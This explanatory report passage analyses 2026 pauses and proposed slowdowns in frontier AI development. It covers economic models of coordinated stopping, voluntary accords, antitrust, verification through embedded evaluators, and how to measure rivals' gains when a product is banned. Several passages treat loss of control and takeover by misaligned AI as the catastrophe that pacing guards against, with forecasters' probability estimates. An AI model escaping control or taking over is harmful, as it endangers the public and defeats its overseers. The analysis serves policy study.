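The timing of OpenAI's announcements limited how much its pauses could influence rivals. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a credible promise to slow down gives rivals a reason to slow down too. A pause disclosed after it has ended can't do that. OpenAI announced the September pause while it was under way, but did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival that had slowed down in response could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

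### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said the September pause had hurt its competitive position, but gave no figures. Its revenue shows no obvious damage so far.

| Revenue in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | about 49% |
| Anthropic | over $11.5 billion | about $17 billion | about 48% |

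The second-quarter figures come from Yicai, and the third-quarter figures are from the first section. The two companies count some cloud sales differently, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals. OpenAI grew by only 18% in the second quarter. In the third, which included the August pause and most of the September one, it grew about as fast as Anthropic.

However, most of a pause's cost should come later. Customers in the third quarter were paying for models that OpenAI had largely finished training, and Astra's release in September probably helped sales. According to Yicai, Altman said in August that the pause would affect releases further in the future.

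A rough calculation shows how such a cost could stay hidden. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI's revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 49% a quarter, and the pauses delayed all of this growth by 25 days, revenue at any later date would be about 10% lower than without them. For a company taking in $10 billion a quarter, that is at least $1 billion a quarter, but it would be hard to notice while revenue was growing by half every quarter. The true cost is probably smaller, because some research continued and sales growth doesn't depend only on new models.

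OpenAI also said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that this would be well worth it.

A developer can therefore pause for a few weeks without visibly losing its place, at least in the short term. That weakens the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. But OpenAI might have paused for months if it had had no rivals. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended.

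### How to tell whether competition is the cause

Testing periods can shrink for reasons other than competition. For example, if software can run in three days the tests that once took employees three weeks, the developer saves time without losing information.

Smaller updates can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer used to release one large model each year, with 12 weeks of tests, and now releases six smaller ones, with two weeks of tests each. Testing time per model has fallen by 83%, but the yearly total is still 12 weeks. This may be just as safe if the developer can judge each update separately. It is less safe if several seemingly minor updates add up to a dangerous ability and nobody compares the latest model with the one from a year earlier.

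Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | When testing time should fall | What should happen to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | When a rival releases a strong model or is about to | The developer drops or shortens tests it had planned |
| Better tools | When the developer starts using new testing software, whatever rivals do | The developer completes the same tests, or more, in less time |
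| Smaller updates | When a new model differs little from the previous one | The developer repeats fewer tests because earlier results still apply |

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when the final version of each release was ready, when testers received it, which tests the developer had planned, which it completed, and how much staff time and computing power it used. They could then compare models that a developer finished just after a rival's surprise launch with similar models it finished when no rival had released anything important. The launch has to be a surprise because a developer that expects one will already have planned around it.

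This comparison would be difficult even with complete records. Leading models now replace one another so quickly that there have been few quiet periods. Developers also release only a handful of major models a year, and each is more capable than the last, which changes the amount of testing it needs.

Faults discovered after launch would provide another check. Serious faults should become more common among comparable models if developers are skipping useful work, but not if better tools explain the shorter tests. A simple count of faults would be misleading, though, because a model with more users and abilities has more chances to go wrong.

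For pauses, the most useful record would be a list of conditions for restarting, written before the pause began. If a developer restarted before meeting its own conditions, just after a rival released a strong model, competition would be a likely reason. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI could collect some of this information, but reportedly not from the company's internal messages, where a manager would be most likely to name a rival as the reason for hurrying.

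## When can rivals slow down together?

OpenAI paused alone in 2026, without knowing whether its rivals would use the time to overtake it. Some developers say they would rather slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

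In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask what makes coordination hard. Each team chooses only once in the race models described earlier, but in their model firms can watch each other and respond.

### A rule for when to stop

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Better technology raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. While either firm is developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

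Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. Another month of development would raise all its future profits by some percentage, but might also destroy them. If the gain is 5% and the chance of disaster is 3%, the firm does better by continuing. If the chance of disaster is 6%, it does better by stopping. The firm therefore continues while the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the hazard:

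d(log *π*)/d*t* > *λ*(*t*)

Here *π* is the firm's profit, *t* is its level of technology and *λ* is the hazard at that level.

Suppose that a month of development raises a firm's profits by 5% and lowers its rival's by 3%. If both firms develop for another month, each gains only 2%. The kind of problem they have then depends on the hazard.

| Hazard per month | What the firms want | What happens |
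|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Both gain from continuing | Both continue |
| 2% to 5% | Both would gain from a joint stop, but each prefers to continue even if the other stops | Both continue, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 5% | Each wants to stop if the other does | Both can stop, as in a coordination problem |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts developers in the middle row, the prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is great enough, they are in the bottom row, where each will stop if it knows its rival will too.

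Once the hazard passes 5%, a firm left racing alone would want to stop at once. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, each can therefore stop first, knowing that its rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh show that the technology never goes past the 5% point if both firms are known to be rational, and that the argument also works for more than two firms.

The firms still stop later than they would under a binding agreement. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 1% a month and doubles every six months. Under an agreement that served both firms, they would stop after six months, when the monthly chance reaches 2% and the total chance of disaster so far is about 8%. Without an agreement, they stop after about 14 months, when the total chance has reached 29%.

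The result also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping protects a firm only from further increases in the hazard. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe but steady hazard would not stop the race, and that firms already facing a high risk have less to lose. The models that broke into Hugging Face already existed, so a halt in training would not remove all the danger from AI.

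### Slow news and distrust

When one firm stops, its rival may take months to find out. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses profits to the rival, which is still improving, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

Suppose the hazard has reached 6% a month and stays there, profits respond as before, and firms discount future profits by 1% a month. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that two rational firms could keep racing forever only if news that one had stopped took more than 80 months on average to reach the other. A disaster would take about 17 months on average to arrive. At that hazard, a delay of a few months would not be enough to keep them racing forever.

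Shorter delays in learning what a rival has done cause a milder problem. Each firm would like to stop second, so both keep developing for a while after they should have stopped. When the delay is short, continuing longer brings little advantage, and the extra development shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Distrust can do more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever it sees. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is twice the proportional gain in profit. If news of a stop takes twice as long as a disaster would on average, the formulas give these results:

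| Chance a firm gives its rival of being willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Willing firms can stop at once, and racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

At even odds, the chance that two willing firms nevertheless race forever is at most about 4%.

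These firms need little trust in each other to stop, because racing would soon destroy them anyway. If the hazard were only 10% above the gain in profit, each firm would have to believe there was about a 44% chance that its rival was willing to stop. Distrust therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to justify stopping.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help firms slow down together. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. At some levels of trust, better monitoring initially breaks up a joint stop, and it must improve much further before it makes stopping first worthwhile.

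### Keeping pace with safety research

Real developers can slow down without stopping and can speed up again later. Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows for both. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than firms can develop at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. "Pacing" means advancing together at the speed of safety research, and "racing" means going as fast as possible.

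Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, profits respond as before, and the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. The paper's main result then gives three ranges:

| Hazard per month when technology is ahead of safety | Which pattern can last |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Only racing |
| 1% to 2.5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 2.5% | Only pacing |

The lower limit is what the two firms together lose by pacing at half speed, which is half of the 2% a month they would gain by racing. The upper limit is what one firm loses by slowing down, which is half of its own 5% gain. Above the upper limit, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. If the hazard rises as technology pulls further ahead of safety, a single "effective" hazard that summarizes the losses from racing replaces the constant one.

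In the middle range, both firms are better off if both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race from then on if the other speeds up.

When safety research moves faster, firms give up less by slowing down. If it moved at 80% of the maximum speed of development, the two limits would fall to 0.4% and 1%. But if technology is already far ahead of safety, firms would give up so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they keep racing, even at a hazard that would otherwise allow pacing.

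Hidden internal models make restraint harder. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could secretly race for months while appearing to hold back. By the time its rival found out, the firm would have a lead the rival could not erase by racing in response. The paper's formula, applied to the same example with future profits discounted by 3% a month, gives the longest time that internal models can stay hidden before pacing breaks down.

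| Hazard per month | Longest time models can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | About 3 months |
| 1.5% | About 18 months |
| 2% | About 46 months |

Secrecy is most harmful when the danger barely justifies restraint. If the danger is above the upper limit, rivals can still slow down together, however long they take to learn what the others are doing. Evaluators who work inside a developer and report on its unreleased models could shorten that delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example.

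These results are reassuring about very high hazards but worrying about moderate ones. The firms in the example would still race at a hazard just under 1% a month, which is about an 11% chance of disaster each year. They count only their own lost profits, but the public would lose far more.

Unlike real developers, the firms also agree on how large the hazard is. A developer that thinks the hazard is low has reason to race even if its rivals think it is high. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, for instance, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race too.

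### How much slower would a common rule be?

A common rule is a limit that binds every competing developer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much the results of such a rule would differ from those of a race. His model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

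Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. Each uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe happens, each keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

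Each developer compares the danger it would avoid by taking another month with the cost of waiting. Under a common rule, the only cost is receiving profits later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. Another month is worth taking if it lowers the total hazard by at least that much. A racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3%:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

The first term is larger than 0.25% because each of the three developers counts only its own share of the benefit from a safer pace. The 7.5% is the value of a better chance at the prize.

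| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule maximizes their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

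The contest for the prize seems to explain most of the danger, but its share depends on the order in which Gan makes two changes. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count the full danger from its own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%.

Even that average depends on how strong Gan assumed the contest to be. Gan chose the strength that would make racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a fast race, but it does not estimate the contest's actual strength.

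The most important inputs are also assumptions. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adds his own assumptions about how large the prize is, how fast computing power grows and how much safety research helps. He also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe, which is another group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

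| | 75% chance of catastrophe in a race | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Length of the period under a common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Reduction in hazard a racing developer requires for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the gap, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

The 48 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share he reports. In the 25% case, a common rule still reduces risk substantially, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest is no longer the main cause of risk on average. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, though these are not specific to a period of rapid progress. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is below about 12%, the model produces no race at 50% research, however strong the contest is.

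The common rule is also extreme, because spending 0.06% of computing power on research is close to a ban. AI still advances in the model only because total computing power doubles every six months. The rule that adds at most a year is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a limit that binds all three. If one developer alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from a shared limit at the same level. This is partly because the developers in Gan's model, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's, cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up.

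Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No developer could then get ahead, and any that sped up would speed up all the others and bear the full danger itself. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some research private. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by losing control of AI, so it leaves out criminals who might use the published research.

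### What have developers agreed to?

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). About 1,200 people signed it at first, and nearly 1,400 had signed by September. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

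The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

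Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August there was still no formal agreement to slow down. He mentioned two plans that could have a similar effect. The White House wanted to vet the most capable models before wide release, and Hassabis had proposed an industry body to test them.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Hassabis and Musk were among the supporters. None of this limited how fast companies could develop AI. The firmest promise that resulted was that Anthropic and OpenAI would let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

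The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. According to Gan, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior, set up an internal team to check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not address how fast companies develop AI.

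| Date in 2026 | Step | What it does about speed | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Open letter by employees | Asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies | Endorses a slower pace | Nothing about speed |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Nothing | Nothing enforceable, though six companies promise controls and audits |
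| 30 November | Anthropic's delay | Postpones one training run by at least six weeks | Only Anthropic, by its own choice |

The accord's signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but they all concern oversight.

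Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. Even if audits led every developer to raise its spending on safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe in his model would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Developers would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. But the model does not account for how well audits work, and an auditor could prevent an accident that extra safety research would not.

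Anthropic has taken the clearest step to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed initial training of its next flagship model from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He said no incident had caused the delay and Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

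Unlike OpenAI's pause in August, Anthropic's delay became public while rivals could still respond to it. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. That gives outsiders something to check, although Anthropic will judge its own progress.

In the same essay, Amodei called for a federal law, because he thinks voluntary measures will never cover everyone. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. A few hours later, OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

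### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to slow research would delay better products. The law is stricter about some kinds of cooperation than others. Courts normally condemn price-fixing without weighing its benefits. But Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which certain joint research ventures and standard-setting activities are judged by a "rule of reason", meaning that a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

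Gan thinks that limits on the pace of research should be treated differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that his model shows an antitrust exemption would be harmless. He cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on speed would be harder to defend, because speed is one of the main things developers compete on.

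Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests how rivals might slow down without signing an agreement that could violate antitrust law. Each firm slows down because it can see what its rival is doing and expects the rival to respond. Antitrust law generally tolerates companies that independently choose similar policies, although public appeals to rivals might make their choices look less independent. A law like the one Amodei proposes would avoid the antitrust problem, since developers would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other.

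### Can developers check on each other?

The information a developer needs to check its rivals' promises depends on what they promised. It needs to know whether they are still training models if they promised to stop completely, or how capable their unreleased models are if they promised to slow down. A limit on research spending, such as Gan's, is probably the hardest to check, because a company could describe research as safety work or customer service.

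Anthropic's delay shows why a slowdown can be hard to verify. A large training run uses a lot of computing power, so somebody inside the company could probably confirm that the delayed run has not begun. It would be harder to confirm that Anthropic's continuing smaller projects are not doing much of the same work.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising tool so far, but their job is mainly to look for safety problems inside one company. They would help rivals slow down together only if they also reported on the company's speed and its rivals believed the reports. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so a company could pass every audit without its competitors learning how far ahead it was.

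Checks may not have to be perfect, however. In the examples above, firms can tolerate months of delay in learning what a rival is doing, as long as the danger is well above the level at which restraint becomes worthwhile, so quarterly inspections might be enough. But if the danger is close to that level, or developers disagree about how large it is, even a few months of secrecy could restart the race.

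### What about China?

A limit that binds only American developers would give Chinese developers time to catch up. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort partly for this reason. Early signs for that effort were poor, as China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

American developers could try a short slowdown without China, but a long one would need China's cooperation or some other way to slow Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, which would leave room for a six-week delay even if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. But Gan's common rule adds 51 months in the 75% case and about 30 in the 25% case, both far longer than the American lead.

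The lead might last longer than this comparison suggests. Followers learn from the leader's published research and products, so if the leader slowed down, they probably would too. But if American developers published everything they learned, as in Gan's ideal case, Chinese developers could also use it unless they were under a limit too. Gan's model doesn't include foreign rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to countries as well as companies. If so, the United States and China could restrain each other without complete trust, provided both thought the danger was high and each could see what the other was doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also cites proposals to enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers. Such a threat might deter cheating, but a government that wrongly suspected cheating could start a serious conflict.

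### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to hold back so that they all earn more. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

The models give this objection some support. Pacing is worthwhile for Fudenberg and Koh's firms only when they expect to earn more from it. Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' joint value, so a cartel would choose the same rule. It leaves out the customers who would have to wait for better AI and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. Counting the customers' interests would favor a faster pace and counting the other victims' interests a slower one, so the common rule could be too slow or too fast.

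A research slowdown also differs from an ordinary cartel because it does not have to reduce supply. Developers that use less computing power for research have more for customers, so existing models could become cheaper or more widely available while better ones took longer to arrive. Gan warns that his model does not include prices or demand, so it cannot show that customers would benefit.

Smaller companies have more reason to worry. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Required tests and audits also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $10 million audit would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a company that took in $100 million. A law could spare most small companies by covering only the most capable models, but it would still cover a newcomer about to catch up with the leaders, the kind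 of competitor a cartel would most want to stop.

Anthropic has a lot to protect. When Amodei proposed his law, it had the highest revenue of any developer and had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. But according to Mowshowitz, Amodei describes his proposals as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. A company that wanted a weak federal law for its own protection would be more likely to support such an override. Anthropic also delayed its own training before any law required its rivals to do the same, which a cartel member would have little reason to do. However, a company could still benefit from a six-week delay if it helps bring about rules that protect its lead for years.

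## How can one tell whether rivals gain when a developer is removed?

A government can remove a developer's product overnight, leaving the developer less time to prepare for losing customers than if it had slowed down by choice. To tell whether rivals gained, one has to know where those customers went and how much rivals would have sold without the removal. Not all of the customers will go to rivals, and rivals' sales may also grow for unrelated reasons.

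### Where the customers go

Economists use the term diversion for the share of a product's lost customers who move to a particular rival. If 100 customers leave developer A and 40 of them go to B, diversion from A to B is 40%. Competition authorities use this measure to judge mergers because high diversion between two products means they compete closely (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021, *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*). Britain's competition authority, for example, asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed.

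Without data on second choices, the simplest guess is that lost customers divide among the remaining options in proportion to their existing shares. Diversion from A to B is then

B's share / (1 − A's share).

Suppose 30% of potential customers use A, 40% use B, 10% use C and 20% buy nothing. If a government removes A, the remaining options have 70% between them, so B gets 40/70, or about 57%, of A's customers.

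| Option | Share before | Change | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −30 | 0 |
| B | 40 | +17.1 | 57.1 |
| C | 10 | +4.3 | 14.3 |
| Buy nothing | 20 | +8.6 | 28.6 |

A rise in market share does not by itself show that a rival has gained, because removing a product automatically raises the others' shares. Among people who buy anything, B's share rises from 50% (40 of 80) to 80% (57.1 of 71.4). It would also have risen to 80% (40 of 50) if all of A's customers had stopped buying and B had gained no customers. A real gain can be seen only in the number of customers, the amount of use or the money spent.

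### Why customers rarely divide in proportion

The proportional rule assumes that customers who lose A will choose among the remaining products in the same way as people who never bought A. The assumption fails when one rival is a close substitute for A. Suppose half of A's customers are programmers who all consider C the next best product, and the other half split among the rivals in proportion to market share. C then gains 17.1 points and B only 8.6, although B was four times as large as C.

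The rule may also fail if the removal affects only some customers. A ban on government purchases affects government buyers, whose second choices may differ from other customers'. One also cannot safely predict the effect of a removal from how customers respond to prices, because a small price rise drives away only those least attached to the product, while a removal affects them all. In Conlon and Mortimer's analysis of car sales, the estimated share of lost customers who would buy no car was around 30% lower for a removal than for a small price rise.

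Many customers already use several developers' models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users of AI assistants and found that only 17.6% used just one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that software companies also use several on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Two popular coding apps used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most but also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro heavily. If such a customer loses Claude, it can send more work to Gemini the same day, which gives Google more usage and revenue but no new customer.

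A developer whose model is removed may also keep its customers if it has other models to sell. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell, but Fradkin saw no obvious change in use of the leading rival models. That suggests many customers were choosing among Anthropic's models rather than among developers. If a government had withdrawn the newer model, they might have returned to the older one.

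Rivals need spare computing power to serve new customers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it could not meet demand, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). In the example above, if B has room for only 10 of the 17.1 points, the customers who make up the other 7.1 must wait, try C or buy nothing.

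Contracts and technical work also make it slower to switch models. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need guarantees about how a supplier handles their data and who is liable for failures. Companies also build tools around a particular model and have to adapt them for another. Customers do switch if they gain enough from it. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But that saving would last, whereas a customer who expects a removed model back in two weeks has little reason to adapt its tools.

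### Fear and sympathy

Removing one company can also change how people see the others. The best-known evidence comes from bankruptcies. In *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, Lang and Stulz (1992) studied how a firm's bankruptcy affected its competitors' share prices. They distinguished a competitive effect, in which rivals benefit by taking over the failed firm's customers, from a contagion effect, in which the failure makes investors worry about the whole industry.

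On average, competitors lost 1% of their value when a firm announced its bankruptcy, so contagion outweighed the gain from losing a competitor. The losses were larger in industries with a lot of debt, and where the bankrupt firm's shares had usually moved in step with its competitors'. In concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines gained value after a competitor's bankruptcy while surviving railroads lost it, which they attribute to the structure of the two industries. Contagion can also make borrowing more expensive. According to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, companies pay higher margins on loans arranged in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy, though the increase is smaller in concentrated industries.

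Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, which suggests that they would benefit from a rival's trouble. But they have also committed to spending enormous sums on computing power regardless of their sales, which burdens them much as debt does. The comparison with bankruptcy is also limited, because a bankruptcy may show that demand is weak, while a government order mainly shows what the government is willing to do. Contagion should therefore be stronger if the government's reason for acting could apply to every developer than if it concerns one company's conduct.

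Removing a developer can raise a rival's expected profits and also make investors fear that the rival will be removed next. Suppose the government removes developer A, and rival B's expected profits rise by 10% because it takes over some of A's customers. If investors now also see a 15% chance that the government will remove B and leave it worthless, B's value is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935. Its share price therefore falls by about 6.5% even as its sales rise. Buyers who share the investors' fear may divide their work among several suppliers or run an open-weight model on their own computers.

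A third effect, publicity, helps the target. People who had never considered the company hear about it in news of the government action, and some may buy its product to show support. Many consumers moved to Claude in March 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Publicity can hide a rival's gain from the ban. Suppose a ban on company A moves government buyers worth 5 points of market share to its rival B, while publicity moves consumers worth 8 points from B to A. B's share falls by 3 points overall, even though B gained all the government buyers that A lost.

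### What each measure counts

None of the usual measures captures all of this, and they can move in different directions.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption share | Firms that pay a developer | Misses extra use by firms that were already paying |
| Token share | Text that a developer's models process | Gives a cheap or wordy model as much weight as an expensive one |
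| Spend share | Money that customers pay | Falls when prices fall, and misses models that customers run themselves |
| Downloads | New installations of an app | Includes people who try it once and never pay |
| Revenue | A developer's total sales | Usually comes out quarterly and mixes many causes |
| Share price | Investors' expectations of future profits | Reflects the company's other businesses and other news |

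Ramp's records of companies' payments can show adoption and spending, and Vercel's records of the requests it routes to AI models can show token use. Neither source covers the whole market, and OpenRouter's data don't either. Fradkin notes that OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and contain an unusually large amount of programming and role-play.

Tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, vary widely in price. In July 2026, according to Taboga, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. If a customer moved a billion output tokens from Claude Fable 5 to GLM-5.2, Anthropic would lose $50,000 in revenue and Zhipu would gain only $4,400. Some models also use more tokens for the same work. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, roughly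 twice as many as the typical model.

Downloads react fastest, so they are useful for detecting publicity. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. By 27 January its app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Because the chart leaves out people who installed an app long ago, it doesn't show that DeepSeek had more users than ChatGPT.

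Share prices provide little evidence about the two most important rivals. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, and OpenAI has not gone public. Google and Meta are public, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so a few extra AI customers would hardly affect their value.

### What would have happened anyway

AI use is growing so fast that almost any developer's sales will be higher a month after a removal than before it. A fair test has to compare the change with the prior trend, the rate at which the measure was already changing. If B's adoption share was growing by 2 points a month and grows by 3 in the month after A's removal, the removal explains at most 1 of those points.

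OpenRouter shows how strong prior trends can be. Taboga tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI there.

| Week beginning | Total tokens | Tokens from the four developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Between January and July 2026, the four developers' share fell by 39 percentage points while their use nearly tripled. At that average rate, their share would fall by almost 4 points in any 18-day period. A study that ignored this trend could wrongly attribute the whole fall to a removal during those 18 days.

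A comparison group makes the estimate more reliable. Researchers measure the change in a rival's share among customers who lost the product, then subtract the change among similar customers who kept it. This method is called difference-in-differences. If B's share rises by 6 points in a country that banned A and by 4 points in a similar country that didn't, the estimated effect of the ban is 2 points. The method works only if B's share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the ban, so researchers check whether it followed similar trends in both beforehand.

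For AI models, it is hard to find a group that the removal doesn't affect, because news coverage crosses borders and, if B runs short of computing power, its service slows down for everyone. A study covering two or three months will also probably include a rival's launch of a new leading model. If that model came out during the ban and appealed more to customers in one country than in the other, its success would look like an effect of the ban.

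### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-studied removal of an AI product before 2026 took place in Italy. On 1 April 2023, the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. ChatGPT returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighboring countries.

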